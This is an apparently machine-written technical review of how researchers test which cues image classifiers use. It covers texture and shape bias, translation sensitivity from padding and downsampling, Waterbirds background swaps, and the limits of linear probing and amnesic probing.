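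If these scores measured the true amount of each cue, and the network's output depended on a weighted sum of the two, shuffling would lower the output more than filtering even if texture had up to about 1.3 times the weight of shape. This is only a rough calculation, since the scores describe pixels rather than what a network can extract from them. Burgert and colleagues also found similar patterns with Gaussian blur, which left a texture score of only 0.35, so unequal suppression is unlikely to explain the whole gap between texture and local shape.

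Shuffling also adds straight lines where unrelated pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the lines from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the relative accuracy of ResNet-50 with basic training to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling. The lines therefore produced about half of the loss for ResNet-50, but only about a seventh of the loss for ConvNeXtV2. They also interrupt some of the object's contours, so not all of this loss is an artefact, but their effect still makes the 27.6% in the table an unreliable measure of reliance on local shape.

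Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, shuffled activations instead of pixels to avoid the lines that shuffling pixels creates. They trained a base network in which each unit responded to only a small area of the image, then trained a second network on its activations, either in their correct positions or in a fixed scrambled order. With correct positions, the second network improved accuracy, especially on human-drawn sketches. With scrambled positions, the improvement disappeared for ImageNet and for a set of animal photographs, and shrank for sketches when the base network's units covered the smallest areas. So convolutional networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts, and how much this helps depends on the images.

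Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, distinguish whether a network can use shape from whether it favours shape over other cues. They argue that much of the disagreement between studies comes from confusing these two questions and from using "shape" to mean different things. They describe experiments in which Nicholas Baker and others altered silhouettes in two ways. Cutting a silhouette apart and rearranging the pieces preserves most of the local contours but destroys the overall shape. Giving its edge a saw-tooth pattern disrupts the local contours but preserves the overall shape. People did better on the saw-tooth silhouettes, and networks did better on the rearranged ones. This suggests that the networks used local shape, but they had trained on photographs and might use global shape in those even if they can't in silhouettes.

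The dispute is also partly about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, so a picture of many bottles counts as bottle texture. For Burgert and colleagues, texture means repeated patterns and fine surface detail, while the contour of a bottle's neck is local shape. A network that responds to bottle necks wherever they appear would be texture-biased on the first definition and reliant on local shape on the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original results may reflect reliance on local shape. Both groups agree that ResNet-50 does not rely mainly on the outline of the whole object.

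### What recent work on texture representations adds

Style transfer assumes that a network's activations can capture what people see as texture. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested this for the Gram matrix, the table of correlations that style transfer matches. Its entry for two filters i and j at one layer is

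G(i, j) = Σ F(i, m) × F(j, m)

where F(i, m) is the activation of filter i at position m, and the sum runs over all positions. Adding up over positions discards the layout of the image.

The researchers computed these Gram matrices for 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "scaly". They grouped the images into 47 clusters by the distances between their matrices, then measured how much information an image's cluster gave about its class. Perfect agreement would give about 5.5 bits. The best layer of any of the 12 convolutional networks reached about 2.7 bits.

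The "texture" in a cue-conflict image is a network's measure of texture, which only partly matches human categories. The texture cue may therefore be less recognisable to people, which makes their answers harder to compare with those of networks. However, the result doesn't show that people missed the textures in the original test. The figure of 2.7 bits also depends on the clustering method, and a decoder trained on the class labels might recover more from the same matrices.

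The networks whose Gram matrices best fitted human texture classes were not the ones that best matched primate vision on Brain-Score, a set of tests based on brain recordings and behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was significant. But with only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 in size to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

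De Paolis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the layers before the output contain both shape and texture information, and that the final classification stage gives texture priority. Hermann and colleagues, for example, could decode the shape class from late layers of networks whose decisions mostly followed texture. The 2026 experiments measured how texture is encoded and did not test decisions, so they neither confirm nor refute a texture bias in classification.

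### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers might use global shape more than convolutional networks do, because they can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer onwards. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less texture bias in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. In their own suppression test, however, the basic vision transformer (ViT) had almost the same results as ResNet-50 with modern training. Two later transformers, DeiT and Swin, were more robust to the disruption of local shape.

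Transformers also show little sign of human-like shape processing in tests with silhouettes. Jarvers and Neumann describe a test in which researchers flipped the top half of a silhouette from left to right and rejoined it to the bottom half. People became less accurate, but networks, including vision transformers, did as well as on the original silhouettes. Hermann and colleagues had earlier replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which is related to the attention used in transformers. The modified network had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version.

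CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match 400 million images with their captions, came closest to people in the suppression test. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language explains this result. The evidence is weak, because DeiT kept 73.0% without training on captions, and CLIP was trained on far more images. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same images with and without text.

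Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that training could also improve these scores without changing which cues a network relies on. Modern training often blanks out parts of images or pastes pieces of one image into another, which resembles the shuffling in the test. The scores also depend on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable class instead, ConvNeXtV2's score with local shape disrupted rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human figure. Modern training didn't always lead to high scores, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0% under the stricter rule.

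### Other tasks and other images

Testing on 16 broad categories probably understates the importance of texture, because telling a dog from a car takes less surface detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. Burgert and colleagues also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which are likely to contain several good cues. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy without texture averaged 62%, below the 79.5% in the table but still above the 24% average with local shape disrupted. The network relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. Classes with unusually high reliance on texture included stingrays and bath towels.

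Results also differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on medical and aerial images. In the medical datasets, apart from greyscale chest X-rays, removing colour lowered accuracy the most consistently. Suppressing texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five aerial datasets. These comparisons used a relative accuracy that subtracts the score expected from guessing, because otherwise tasks with few classes would seem less affected by any change.

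Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so a classifier that relies on texture to recognise them may be using the right cue. A human-level shape bias would be a poor goal for that task.

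## Size, position and background: changing one cue at a time

Texture and shape are hard to separate because most ways of changing one also change the other. An object's size, position and background are easier to change on their own. Experimenters can render the same star at fifty sizes or paste the same bird onto a hundred backgrounds, so they can measure reliance on these cues almost exactly as the definition requires.

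### The controlled sweep

In a controlled sweep, an experimenter renders or edits the same object at many values of one variable, holds everything else fixed, and plots the network's output against that variable. If the curve is flat, the output doesn't depend on the variable over the range tested, at least for that object.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested InceptionResNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They plotted its score for the correct class as they moved an object sideways in small steps and, in a separate sweep, as they enlarged it in small steps. Neighbouring images looked the same to a person, but the curves were jagged, and the score sometimes collapsed after a change of one pixel.

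The curve is more informative when compared with the distribution of the variable in the training data. Suppose we vary the size z continuously from −1 to +1 in the network from the worked example, which computes 3s + 2z. As the figure grows, the probability of "star" for a star rises from 73% to 99%, while the probability of "moon" for a moon falls from 99% to 73%. Larger size therefore raises the probability of the correct class for stars and lowers it for moons. This matches the training data, where 95% of the large figures were stars, and suggests a size shortcut. A network that had merely seen few small figures would do worse on both small stars and small moons.

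The experimenter has to plot each class separately to tell a size shortcut from a failure to generalise. The average probability of the right answer over both classes is 86% for both the smallest and the largest figures, so the average hides the shortcut. If the curves for both classes drop only at sizes that were rare in training, the network has probably failed to generalise to those sizes, which matters only if they occur in use.

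### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to position

The common belief that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears comes partly from confusing equivariance with invariance, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021). A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving the object moves the pattern of activations by the same amount. This is equivariance, whereas invariance means that the output doesn't change at all. A network could turn equivariance into invariance by averaging each filter's activations over all positions, because the average doesn't depend on where the pattern is. This works only if the pattern moves without changing, and padding and downsampling both interfere with that.

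Padding is needed because a 3 × 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image extends beyond the image. Most networks fill the missing places with zeros. A unit at the edge therefore receives zeros that a unit in the middle doesn't, and the two can have different activations even when the whole image is white. Later layers combine neighbouring activations, so the difference spreads inwards from the border.

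Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether VGG16 and ResNet-152 encode position. They froze both networks after ImageNet training, then trained one small convolutional layer on activations from five depths to produce an image that gets steadily brighter from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so the layer could succeed only if the activations indicated horizontal position.

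On new photographs, the rank correlation between the produced picture and the target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but 0.01 when the small layer worked directly from the pixels. Black images gave 0.75 and 0.99, so the information can't have come from the photographs' content. The correlation was higher for deeper layers, rising from 0.10 with activations from the first of VGG16's five blocks to 0.66 with those from the last.

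To find the source, the researchers removed the zero padding from VGG16 but kept its weights. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38, though some of this drop may reflect general damage, because the network had learned its weights with padding. A second test avoided that problem by adding one pixel of padding to the small layer, with no network behind it. This raised the layer's correlation from 0.01 to 0.27.

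In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) later compared many ways of treating the border and concluded that networks without padding do not encode position, and that position information can help or hurt performance depending on the task. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), averaging over positions does not remove this information, because it remains encoded in the channels, meaning the separate filters of a layer. If one filter responds mostly near the left border and another mostly near the right, the two averages still indicate which side an object is on.

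These experiments show that networks encode position. They don't show that a classifier's answer depends on it.

### One-pixel shifts

Downsampling can make a classifier's output depend on an object's position. Many layers keep only every second position of an activation map to save computation. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a unit that responds only when a particular part of an object is exactly at the centre of its field of view. If the network keeps only the even positions, the response is lost whenever that part is on an odd pixel. Averaging over the remaining positions can't restore it.

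Repeated downsampling makes this worse. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. By the sampling theorem, the problem would disappear if the activations varied smoothly enough across the image that downsampling left at least two samples for each cycle of their finest variation. Blurring the activations before downsampling brings a network closer to this condition, but Azulay and Weiss found it to be a partial solution at best.

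To measure how often the problem occurs, they shifted each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the network's top label changed. In one version they cropped the photographs as in training and shifted the crop diagonally. In another they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224 × 224 pixel square, and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the share of photographs whose label changed. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that supply their own trained versions of each network.

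| Network | Cropped photograph | Photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

When two classes are almost tied, a tiny shift in probability can change the label, so the researchers also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For ResNet-50, it changed by 4 to 9 percentage points on average, which is a lot for an image change that people can't see.

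They also trained classifiers on activations from different depths. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label in fewer than 5% of cases with early layers, and the share grew with depth, which is consistent with each round of downsampling adding to the problem. These networks are old, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern ones still handle small, realistic image transformations poorly.

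### Learning an object in one place

Biscione and Bowers tested much larger shifts. They placed small pictures, such as handwritten characters, clothes or rendered objects, at the left edge of a black canvas and trained networks to classify them there. They then tested the same pictures on a 19 × 19 grid of points across the canvas and plotted accuracy as a heat map. Because the pictures were not new, any errors had to come from the change of position.

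Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained location. Most networks trained from random weights got worse quickly as the picture moved away from that location. AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance over the canvas as a whole. Networks pretrained on ImageNet always did better, although the new pictures looked nothing like ImageNet photographs. The researchers suspected that random cropping during ImageNet training had shown these networks objects in many positions. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with simple pictures placed all over the canvas. In most cases the networks then recognised newly learned objects in new places far above chance, though pretraining on very simple pictures helped little with more complex ones.

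Networks can also lose the ability to recognize objects in different positions. One group of networks learned to classify rendered objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, then was trained further on the same objects at a single location. Their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 79.56%. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the extra training taught the networks to ignore areas where nothing had appeared.

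All classes appeared in the same place during this extra training, so position gave no information about the label. It was a nuisance variable but not a shortcut, yet the network's output came to depend on it. People, by contrast, usually recognise a newly learned object elsewhere in their field of view. A balanced dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore a nuisance variable. The training images also have to cover the range of values that the variable will take in use.

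One of their checks distinguishes encoding position from relying on it. When they gave VGG16 a layer that averages over positions, it reached 98% across the canvas even without pretraining. VGG16 uses zero padding, so its activations probably still carried information about position, but that information had almost no effect on the labels it predicted. ResNet-50 already has such a layer and still failed without pretraining. Its heat map showed a checkerboard pattern, which researchers generally attribute to downsampling.

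### Enlarging one cue at the expense of another

Enlarging one cue can change which cue decides the label, even when the object as a whole stays the same size. Wolff and Wolff (2022) studied this in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* with an experiment they call the pairs matrix. They began with ten simple cues: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each of the 45 possible pairs defined a class of images that showed both cues on a black background. They divided the 45 classes into nine datasets of five, so that every cue appeared in exactly one class of each dataset, and trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset.

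Both cues in a pair predict the class perfectly, so the network can rely on either. Suppose images of one class contain a plus sign and a banded texture, and images of another contain a blue circle and a triangle. After training, the researchers show the network a plus sign together with a blue circle. If it chooses the plus sign's class, the plus sign influenced it more than the circle did. They tested all 45 combinations, with 100 images of each, and scored every cue by how often the network chose its class when the cue was present.

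The more pixels a cue covered, the more often the network chose its class. When the researchers reversed the sizes, making the largest shape, colour and texture small and the smallest ones large, the preferences reversed too. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for shape, colour or texture.

The network also chose the blue circle's class less often when the circle's hue varied between images, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, or when it was missing from some training images of its class. Wolff and Wolff summarise this as preference equals signal minus noise, where the signal is the number of pixels. This is a rule of thumb rather than a fitted formula, since they give no common scale for the terms. It is also incomplete, because networks can learn to rely on a single-pixel cue.

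The result agrees with the finding by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that a network relied too much on the larger of two coloured shapes. It also complicates test design because, as Wolff and Wolff point out, enlarging a cue only in the test images can make an unchanged network appear to prefer it. When they removed the texture around the objects in the cue-conflict images and shrank the objects to half size, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 87.7%. A network's preference between two cues therefore depends on the cues' sizes, and the fairest sizes to test are those that occur in use.

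### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Background doesn't vary in small steps, so researchers usually compare a few kinds. The standard Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images, in which 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only about 240 birds are on the opposite background. The test set is more balanced.

Group-wise testing divides the test images by label and background into four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In Wang and Lu's experiments, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 96.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 75.8%, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Accuracy was 98.1% on birds whose background matched their label.

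The gap between groups suggests reliance on the background but doesn't measure it, because the groups contain different birds and some of the errors would occur on any background. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze a ResNet-50 and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. The classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2% when trained on the standard Waterbirds images. It reached 82.9% when trained on equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, with the same frozen network and amount of data.

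The correlation in the training data thus accounts for about 23 points of the loss, and about 17 points remain without it. The 17-point figure is uncertain because it varied by about 4 points between runs. Darbinyan and colleagues also note that the method used to train a linear classifier can greatly change its worst-group accuracy, so a low score can't be attributed to the frozen network alone.

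Small groups bias the worst-group score downward. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on all four groups and the tester has 100 images of each. Chance alone will typically shift each measured accuracy by about 4 points, and the lowest of the four will be about 76% on average. A worst-group score a few points below the average is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the groups are large.

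### Swapping the background behind the same object

A swap avoids comparing different birds. An image in Waterbirds has the form

image = mask × bird + (1 − mask) × background

where the mask is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. Changing the background and keeping the other terms leaves the same bird in the same place at the same size. Wang and Lu replaced each land background with a water background and each water background with a land one, choosing the replacement without regard to the species of bird. The change in the network's score is then the effect of the background on that image.

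Removing the background cue at the input raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7% and lowered accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds from 98.1% to 93.0%. Both changes would be expected if the background had been causing errors in the worst group and helping the network classify the matching birds.

For ordinary photographs, the ImageNet-9 Background Challenge provides ready-made background swaps. It sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories and pastes each object onto a background from the same category and onto one from a randomly chosen category. A third version keeps the object and removes the natural background. If a classifier does better with same-category backgrounds than with random ones, it relies on the background, because the object is the same in both.

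### Removing the background partway through a network

In Wang and Lu's experiment, the network trained on the correlated images as usual and received the original picture, background included, at its first layer. The researchers then removed the background's activations at a later layer. The paper's full title states that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which could be misread to mean that the background was missing from the picture or from the training data.

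They ran each picture and its swapped version through the same frozen network and stored the activations of both. At one chosen layer, they took the activations of the original picture and replaced those at the background's position with the ones from the swapped version. The activations at the bird's position stayed as they were. The remaining layers then computed a score as usual. Wang and Lu repeated this separately for each layer and calculated

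W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of swapped picture)

If the original picture scores 6 and the swapped picture scores 2, the background contributes 4. A score of 2 after the replacement gives W = 1, so the replacement removed the whole effect. A score of 5 gives W = 0.25, so three quarters of the effect remained.

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in when W falls to 0.2 or below and stays there for at least three consecutive layers. This happened for 91% of the Waterbirds pairs in ResNet-50 and 93% in the vision transformer, typically around 60% of the way through the network. These percentages describe only pictures where the network relied on the background, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the swap lowered the score by at least 0.5.

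This probably happened because some information about the background had reached the activations at the bird's position by the later layers, so replacing the other activations no longer removed it. The difference between the two sets of activations had usually begun to spread beyond the background's position before W fell.

Some of this follows from the design of the networks. A vision transformer usually classifies from one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the whole image. Wang and Lu never replaced this vector, so replacing the background's activations after the last layer can't have any effect. The experiment also shows the depth at which these activations stop controlling the output, which varied from picture to picture. A tester who switches off the activations at a cue's location in a late layer and sees no change in the output therefore has no evidence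 that the network ignores the cue.

### Whether edited images are a fair test

All of these methods test a network on altered images, and the network may respond to the alteration instead of the cue. For example, photographs on a black square are unlike most training images, and in Azulay and Weiss's results the PyTorch networks changed their labels about three times as often on them as on crops. The photographs on black were also usually shown at a smaller scale, so the border may not explain the whole difference.

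Azulay and Weiss reply that a fully invariant network would give the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, whether or not the pattern resembled the training images. That is a good answer to the claim that convolution guarantees invariance, but it doesn't show how often a classifier will fail on ordinary photographs. The figures for crops are more relevant to that question because the crops follow the training procedure. Even so, a one-pixel shift changed between 5% and 14% of the labels.

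Comparing two edited images is better than comparing an edited image with an original. Both versions in the one-pixel test have the same black border, and both ImageNet-9 versions contain a pasted object. Wang and Lu applied the same idea with a sham edit, which replaces a background with another of the same type. Suppose that replacing a lake with a forest lowers the "waterbird" score by 3 points, and replacing it with a different lake lowers it by 1. The lake-to-lake swap involves the same cutting and pasting but no change from water to land, so only the remaining 2 points can count as reliance on the type of background.

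In Wang and Lu's experiment, sham edits did not reproduce the pattern of early control followed by lock-in. Replacing activations in random regions outside the cue didn't either, but this second check doesn't cover pictures with small birds. Each random region had to be as large as the cue, which is impossible when the cue is a background that covers more than half of the picture, so the researchers left such pairs out.

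Another control is to apply the same edit to a network that could not have learned the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues did this with coloured patches on skin lesions, and sensitivity fell in that network too, though by less. The Waterbirds dataset partly avoids this difficulty because its training images are also pasted together, so an image with a swapped bird looks no more artificial than the training images. However, waterbirds on land are rare in the training set, and the network may do badly on them partly for that reason.

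Experimenters can also repeat a test with a different editing method. Wang and Lu drew a second set of backgrounds at random, without requiring the opposite type, and compared the depth of lock-in for 2,312 pairs. The two sets of depths had a rank correlation of 0.79, and for 60% of the pairs they differed by no more than a tenth of the network's depth. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of background. But both sets used the same masks to cut out the birds, so the cut edges could still have affected both results.

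## Decoding cues from a network's activations

Decoding measures only what a network encodes, without changing anything, whereas sweeps, swaps and cue-conflict images all make a change and record its effect on the output. Neuroscientists also decode brain recordings, and have recovered the size and position of objects from activity in the visual cortex of monkeys.

### Training and testing a linear decoder

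Each image produces a vector of activations h at the chosen layer of the frozen network, and a linear decoder turns this vector into one score for each value of the cue:

scores = W × h + b

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts W and b to make the cue's correct value more probable. The cue can differ from the property the network classifies. For example, a researcher can decode colour from a network that classifies shapes.

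A decoder's accuracy means little without a baseline. With seven equally common colours, guessing is right 14.3% of the time. The baseline is higher if one value is more common. For example, if 90% of the figures are large, always answering "large" is 90% accurate.

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same layers but random weights. Random filters preserve some of the information in an image, so a decoder can often recover cues from a network that never learned them. Accuracy above chance suggests that the activations carry information about the cue, but only a comparison with the untrained network shows whether training made the cue easier to decode.

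The test images should also include values of the features not being decoded that were absent from the decoder's training images. Suppose a layer has one unit for each combination of shape and size: small star, large star, small moon and large moon. A linear decoder can identify the shape perfectly by adding up the two star units, but the layer has no general code for shape. A medium-sized star might activate none of the four units, and the decoder would then do no better than chance. Testing on new images of small and large figures would not reveal this failure.

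A decoder can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label, so a decoder could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A linear decoder was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A decoder with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly increased the capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer linear decoders.

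### What networks encode before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained decoders on the activations of networks that had learned from two sets of artificial images. Each image in the Navon dataset shows a large letter (the shape) made of small letters (the texture), as in the earlier study of texture bias by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith. The 3,250 images cover every pair of different letters at five positions, with random rotations. The Trifeature dataset combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. It has 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations, with the object at varying positions and angles.

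Each network learned to classify one target feature. The researchers held out three values of each non-target feature for validation. A network that learned colours, for example, trained on seven shapes and seven textures, and every validation image had a held-out shape or texture. They trained the decoders on images in which the features were uncorrelated, so a decoder could not infer the colour from the shape.

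A linear decoder on the last of the five convolutional layers in an untrained AlexNet identified both the shape and the texture of Navon images with more than 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. On Trifeature images, colour was the easiest feature to decode from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Accuracy fell with each of AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones.

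Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network but could still be decoded above chance. For example, training on shape made texture less decodable, but someone who compared decoding accuracy only with chance would conclude that the network had learned about texture.

The narrow layers may explain some of this loss. Hermann and Lampinen reduced AlexNet's hidden fully connected layers to 29 units each for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, which left less room for irrelevant features. They describe the effect of layer width as an open question. The loss also appeared in ResNet-50, so narrow layers can't be the whole explanation.

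### When several cues predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen then made two features of the Trifeature images predict the label equally well. In one dataset, every shape had its own colour, so a network could classify the images perfectly using either feature. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, and shape was much less decodable. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order of colour, shape and texture, which was also the order of decodability before training.

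The losing feature could even become less decodable than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly. Training therefore doesn't always make a useful cue more decodable.

Decoding from an untrained network may thus be a way to predict which cue will dominate using little compute. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers tested only two pairs of features and never set colour against texture. The order also depends on the particular shapes and textures. The advantage of shape in these experiments doesn't contradict the texture bias of ImageNet networks, since the training images were different and the researchers did not crop them. The researchers also measured which features could be decoded, while the cue-conflict test measures the network's decisions.

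In another experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of images, where 10% meant no correlation. The second feature's decodability mostly stayed at or below the untrained level, even as the correlation rose. The drop from that level was roughly constant until the match reached 90%, when decodability rose slightly above the untrained level in AlexNet.

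Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance as well as decodability in a task without images. The input was a string of 32 binary numbers. Half of them encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a difficult one, which requires checking whether two numbers differ. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

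The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. A decoder could recover the difficult feature well only when the network relied on it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. But the easy feature could still be decoded fairly well even when it didn't predict the label at all. Successful decoding was therefore good evidence that the network relied on the difficult feature, but poor evidence that it relied on the easy one. Many shortcuts, such as a coloured patch, are probably easy features. Easy features also dominated the paper's comparisons of representational similarity.

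### From "decodable" to "used"

The usual argument that a network uses whatever a decoder can find depends on four premises:

1. The decoder has not simply memorised its answers.
2. The information it finds is about the cue itself, rather than about something correlated with the cue.
3. The network carries this information because its task requires it.
4. The later layers compute the output from the same pattern of activations that the decoder uses.

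Control tasks and held-out feature values guard against memorisation, but correlated features are harder to exclude. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a decoder can give weight to a correlated feature even when the cue's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their decoder maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. A background decoder trained on the standard Waterbirds images might therefore respond partly to the bird. Training the decoder on images where the features are uncorrelated, as Hermann and Lampinen did, avoids this problem.

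Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A decoder could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on as much ordinary data. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialized vectors, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Most image classifiers are also pretrained, so a decodable cue may be left over from pretraining.

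The last premise treats the decoder as a stand-in for the network's later layers. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, discusses the same assumption in neuroscience and warns that machine-learning classifiers pick up correlations whether or not later processes use them. *Pretty Linear Liars*, by Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), shows how the choice of decoder can make this worse. They studied decoders that predict a number by least squares. If we describe the activations along uncorrelated directions, the decoder's weight on each direction is

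weight = covariance with the cue / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the cue, while another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the decoder points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

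Emneby and colleagues decoded people's birth years from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then took the value along the decoder's direction from one person's activations, inserted it into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. The unpenalised decoder fitted the birth years best, but its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitable penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction chosen directly for its effect on the output. Part of the unpenalised decoder's better fit is overfitting, since the researchers measured it on the decoder's training data. But they found the same mismatch between fit and intervention error in a small network where they could use every possible input, so overfitting doesn't fully explain it.

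The activations from which a feature is easiest to decode can also differ from those that affect an image classifier's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. This type of network has an activation vector for each image patch and another for the class token, which collects information for the answer. They copied the vector at an object's position from one image into the network's processing of another. In the last layers, a decoder could predict the total count from an object's vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, where decoding was much less accurate, copying a single object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

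Decoding failed in the last layers partly because the network uses a class token, as in Wang and Lu's experiment with backgrounds. It may have been weak in the middle layers partly because the decoders had too little training data, about 750 images for vectors of 768 numbers. Still, copying the vector changed the network's answer, so weak linear decoding is poor evidence that a network ignores a cue.

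### Erasing a decoded direction

Supporters of decoding can accept all of these objections and still use the decoder as the first step of a causal test. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, propose finding the directions from which a cue can be decoded, erasing them from the activations, and observing the output. If w is the decoder's direction, scaled to length 1, the erased activations are

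h′ = h − (w · h) × w

A decoder that uses direction w now gets the same value for every image. Other directions may still carry the cue, so the researchers train a new decoder on h′, erase its direction too, and repeat until a linear decoder does no better than always giving the most common answer. They call this iterative null-space projection (INLP).

In the stars-and-moons example, suppose a layer has one unit for shape, s, and one for size, z. If a network computes the score 3s + 2z, erasing z leaves 3s, so the score of a large star falls from 5 to 3. Erasing z does not change the score of a network that computes 2s.

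Removing any large set of directions can damage a network, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before erasure.

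| Property | Commonest answer | Decoder accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
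| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase starts were easy to decode, but erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers, so the result shows only that the output step doesn't need it. Erasing the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random dimensions, and accuracy recovered fully when the researchers supplied the labels, which is fairly strong evidence that the output depends on parts of speech. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, random removal was nearly as harmful, and supplying the labels restored accuracy to only 73.8%.

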